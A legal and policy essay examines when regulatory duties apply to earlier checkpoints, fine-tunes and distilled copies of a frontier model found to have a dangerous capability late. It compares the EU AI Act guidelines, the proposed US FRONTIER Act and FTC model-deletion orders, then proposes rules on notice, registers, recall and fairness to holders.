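It is fair for duties to start when a model crosses a compute threshold, because the developer can estimate the model's training compute before the run begins. A designation depends on the Commission's assessment, which a provider can't reliably predict, so it makes sense for duties to start only when the provider learns of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

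The case closest to a late discovery is the reversal of an exemption. Suppose the Commission had exempted M in April because its developer forecast mediocre test scores. The August results would probably be a substantial change in the facts behind that decision, so the developer would have to notify the Commission again. If the Commission then withdrew the exemption, M would, in the guidelines' wording, "become" a model with systemic risk, which suggests that the duties would not reach back to April. That is fair to a developer whose forecast was honest, but the guidelines use the same wording for a provider that won its exemption with misleading information. In that case, the duties ought to run from the original crossing.

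The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the level to change over time. By 2028, M could be far behind the best models and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. A rule aimed at that danger would have to require testing old copies for the ability itself.

P could end up with a start date that the partner could not have known. If the Commission decided in the autumn that the partner's fine-tuning had significantly changed the model, the partner would arguably have been a provider since June, despite staying far below the one-third limit. Formally designating P would be fairer because the safety duties would begin only once the partner knew about them.

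### Models older than the rules

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. M's developer gets no extra time, because it first supplied C in March 2026. But the extension covers an older model's whole lifecycle. If the developer had sold C in March 2025 and finished M that autumn, M's deadline would also have been August 2027, even though no customer had seen the finished model before the rules applied.

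The law firm Clifford Chance reads the guidelines in much the same way in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* The firm says the original provider can argue that a model keeps the old deadline after later changes, unless the provider carries out a new large pre-training run. It calls the guidelines' answers partial and advises companies to weigh all the available documents. It is hard to see why a developer should gain two years for a finished model by selling an unfinished one early. Limiting the extension to versions already on the market in August 2025 would remove that advantage.

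Providers of these older models also do not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn anything, if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each case in their copyright policy and training-data summary, so the Commission probably had copyright and data records in mind. A provider could hardly rely on this exemption to keep selling a model that helps people make weapons. Even if it could, the exemption covers only retraining and unlearning, and the Commission could still ask the provider to add filters or withdraw the model.

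The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, the day after M's test results arrived. The Commission announced that it would fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". M's developer would probably escape a fine if it had skipped the risk assessment it owed in March but completed it in July.

### Grace periods in the FRONTIER Act

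The FRONTIER Act's requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and its grace periods also depend on size. Under the U.S. House text, a company that grows into a large frontier developer has 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register, or a year from the bill's enactment if that is later. Suppose the bill had been law for several years, and the partner that trained C to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP qualified as large on 1 August. Its framework would be due by 30 October and would have to cover all its frontier models, including any already released.

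The 90-day grace period does not help when a company stays the same size and one of its models turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The transparency report has no grace period either, since a developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A test result is neither a deployment nor a modification, so the August results would not require a new report on M.

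For the very largest developers, the bill does provide for late discoveries. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent verifier, licensed by the government, to assess how it controls catastrophic risk. New information or "emergent model capabilities" may later undermine a favourable finding. The verifier must then file a further report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If M's verifier reached it on 3 August, the latest dates would be:

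| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 August | The verifier reports to the government and the developer |
| 17 August | The developer tells the verifier what it will do |
| 24 August | The verifier gives its opinion of the plan |
| 31 August | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary of Commerce |

If the verifier thought the risk was catastrophic and imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Four weeks is quick for an outside audit, but the partner is not involved in the process, and the bill does not require anyone to tell it what the verifier found.

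The bill's rule on changed thresholds is more cautious. A change takes effect at least 180 days after the Under Secretary publishes it, and applies only to obligations that arise afterwards. If the compute threshold rose to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, M would drop out of the frontier class, but its developer would still have to file the report that was due when it released M. The harder case, in which a new threshold puts an unchanged model above the line, cannot arise because the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds.

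That case could arise in the EU, where the Commission can adjust the threshold in response to technical progress. The guidelines' paragraph on this power has no transitional rule. If the threshold fell to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, S, at 6.7 × 10^24, would be above it without any change to its weights. Its developer could probably notify the Commission within the usual two weeks, but a full risk assessment would take longer.

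For M's family, the start dates would be:

| Model | EU | FRONTIER Act, if it had been law |
|---|---|---|
| M | When the run passed 10^25 FLOP | Report due at release |
| C | The same date, as a stage of M | None, because C is below 10^26 FLOP |
| P | None, unless the Commission finds a significant change | None |
| S | None, unless the Commission designates it | None |

Neither system makes 1 August a start date for any of the four, so the partner could go on selling P exactly as before.

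### Deletion orders from the FTC

Since 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models they had already built from wrongly obtained data.

The first case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their photos, and falsely promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) note that this appeared to be the first settlement in which the FTC required a company to delete intellectual property developed from such data, as well as the data itself.

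The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. The company then had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. It could keep material it was otherwise legally required to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to describe what it kept and why.

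This definition has no minimum share. If wrongly collected data had been among M's first 50 trillion training tokens, the same wording would cover C, M and almost certainly P, whose weights come from C. S is a harder case because it learned from M's outputs and may never have processed the data itself. A drafter who wanted to include S would have to mention outputs as well as data, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers do.

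The Everalbum order bound the company, its successors, its staff and agents, and anyone in "active concert or participation" with them who had actual notice of the order. It did not require Everalbum to notify customers who might already hold copies of its models. In 2023 the FTC went further with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops. The proposed order required Rite Aid to delete, "and direct third parties to delete", the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid would breach the order if it failed to send that instruction, but a third party might not breach it by ignoring the instruction, so a company in Rite Aid's position also needs contracts that let it insist on deletion.

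The public record shows little about what companies actually deleted. Everalbum, later renamed Paravision, said it had already deleted the training data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked for the company's compliance report, and the FTC (2021) promised to publish it. The report, which goes through the order part by part, is now public in redacted form. It is the company's own account, though the order also lets the FTC demand records and interview staff.

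WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had illegally collected from children under 13, according to the FTC. But WW may have had no such algorithms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had alleged that Kurbo trained an algorithm on the data. The law firm expected that model deletion might become a standard penalty in FTC settlements, even where the use of a model was not the real issue.

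A safety rule could use the same broad definition, 90-day limit and sworn statement, but it would need a different justification because the FTC's orders respond to misconduct. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, wanted the FTC to "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" from unlawfully collected images. But M's developer and the partner may have followed every rule when C changed hands. The Everalbum order also left the company free to build new face recognition models if it first informed users and got their consent. Consent doesn't make a dangerous capability safer, so a safety rule has to cover replacement models too.

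### Weights that anyone can download

The partner's copy of C is at least in a known place, but if M's developer had published S in June, nobody would know by August who had copies of it.

The US government's January 2025 export rule on model weights, which it withdrew in May 2025, exempted published weights. Such an exemption is realistic, since a licence requirement can't control a file that is already freely available. But it also gives developers a reason to publish models that might otherwise be controlled, and publication can't be undone.

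It would be sensible to exempt the published weights and unchanged copies of them, but to treat a private descendant like any other fine-tune. If a company fine-tunes the published S in private, the new weights exist only on its own machines, where a regulator can still restrict them.

The developer can still remove the published file of S from its own site and ask model-sharing sites to do the same, which would stop casual users but not someone with a saved copy. A regulator can require companies that offer S as an online service to add filters, and such companies are much easier to find than individual users. It can also warn those who guard against the particular danger, such as suppliers of biological materials. None of these measures can retrieve saved copies, so the assessment before publication needs a wider safety margin than one for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

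### What a rule has to state

A rule that deals properly with earlier copies would need provisions on six points:

1. The start date. Duties tied to compute can start at the crossing. Duties tied to a dangerous capability should start when the developer learns of it, or when competent testing would have revealed it, so that a developer gains nothing by postponing tests.
2. The relatives covered. These should include earlier checkpoints of the same run and students made before the discovery, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers normally miss.
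3. A register of recipients. It should record who received which file and when, and whether they may pass it on.
4. Notice to holders. The developer should have to warn everyone on the register within days.
5. A power to restrict or recall copies, which a regulator can use directly against whoever holds them.
6. Published weights. The rule should state which measures replace a recall.

The register has to start with the first copy that leaves the company, even if the run has not yet crossed the threshold, because M's developer could not reliably reconstruct in August who had passed files to whom since March. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to renew their registration when they transfer ownership of a frontier model, but this would not help find C. C is not a frontier model, licensing it does not transfer ownership, and the registration lists the developer's own addresses, owners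 and contacts.

The bill is also weak on notice. An emergency order binds outsiders only if they know about it, but the Secretary does not have to publish provisional orders, which precede final ones and can last up to 45 days. If the developer said nothing during that time, the partner might never learn that an order existed. A good notice would tell the partner which model had the capability, what kind of harm it could cause and what to do in the meantime, without explaining how to draw the capability out. The developer of M should also publish a short version, because O's developer would not be on any register if it bought M's answers from a reseller.

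Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for safety measures, including a recall. The Commission could ask M's developer to recall M, and since C is legally the same model, the request could cover C. But C is on the partner's servers, so the developer can get it back only if the contract provides for that or the partner cooperates. P has no clear provider to receive a request. In the United States, a House bill unveiled in July 2026 would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Shutting down M on its developer's servers would leave C running on the partner's.

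The power should therefore apply to holders as well as providers. A regulator should be able to forbid the partner from sharing the weights, then require it to block dangerous uses, and order deletion only if these measures were not enough. A sworn statement of deletion, as in Everalbum's case, would make a false claim risky but could not prove that no backup survived.

### Fairness to holders and continuing risk

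The partner can reasonably complain, because it received C when no test had shown a danger, paid for the fine-tuning and sold P to customers who now depend on it. If the status of a copy can change at any time, partners will pay less for checkpoints or refuse them, and small companies will be the least able to cope with a sudden ban.

But the danger of a copy does not depend on when it was made. If C can help with a biological weapon, a March copy is as useful to an attacker as a September copy, and more attractive if the law exempts it. A permanent exemption for earlier copies would also encourage developers to hand over checkpoints early and test late, because each month of delay would add to the number of exempt copies.

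Both concerns carry weight, and a rule can largely meet them by separating past conduct from future duties. The partner should face no penalty for using C and selling P before it received notice, unless it already knew of the danger or had deliberately avoided finding out. After the notice, it should have the same duties as a company that receives C today, with more time for the steps that are slow. The exact periods are a matter of judgement, but they could look like this:

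| Time after the notice | What the partner does |
|---|---|
| At once | Stops sharing the weights of C and P, and secures the files |
| Within a week | Blocks P's answers in the dangerous subject |
| Within 90 days | Tests P for the capability found in M |
| After the tests | Lifts the restrictions, keeps them or withdraws P |

The EU's two-year extension for older models is reasonable for documentation and copyright policies but far too long for a known weapons capability. A week is plenty of time for a company to switch on a filter that M's developer already has. The 90 days for testing match the period that the FRONTIER Act gives growing companies to write a framework. The partner may have no biologists, so M's developer should share its August tests with the partner, or with an independent tester if the questions are hazardous.

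Restrictions also need a way to end. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final emergency order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and the Secretary must lift an order once the activity would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. These limits protect a partner whose model turns out to be harmless. A model that does have the capability won't lose it just because 90 days have passed, so renewal should depend on whether the partner's safeguards work.

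The rule should also decide who bears the cost. M's developer is usually the better choice, because it planned a run that would cross the threshold and chose to supply a checkpoint before it had finished testing. It could refund the licence fee for C and pay for testing P. The partner's claim is weaker if it knew that C was unfinished and paid less in return for taking the risk.

Some holders need only some of the duties. Suppose a hospital runs a compressed copy of M on an isolated computer to summarise patient records. Few people can use it, and none of them can download the weights. A regulator could let the hospital keep the copy if it secured the file, kept a record of who used it and did not pass it on. A company that offers the same copy to the public over the internet should have to add safeguards immediately or take it offline.
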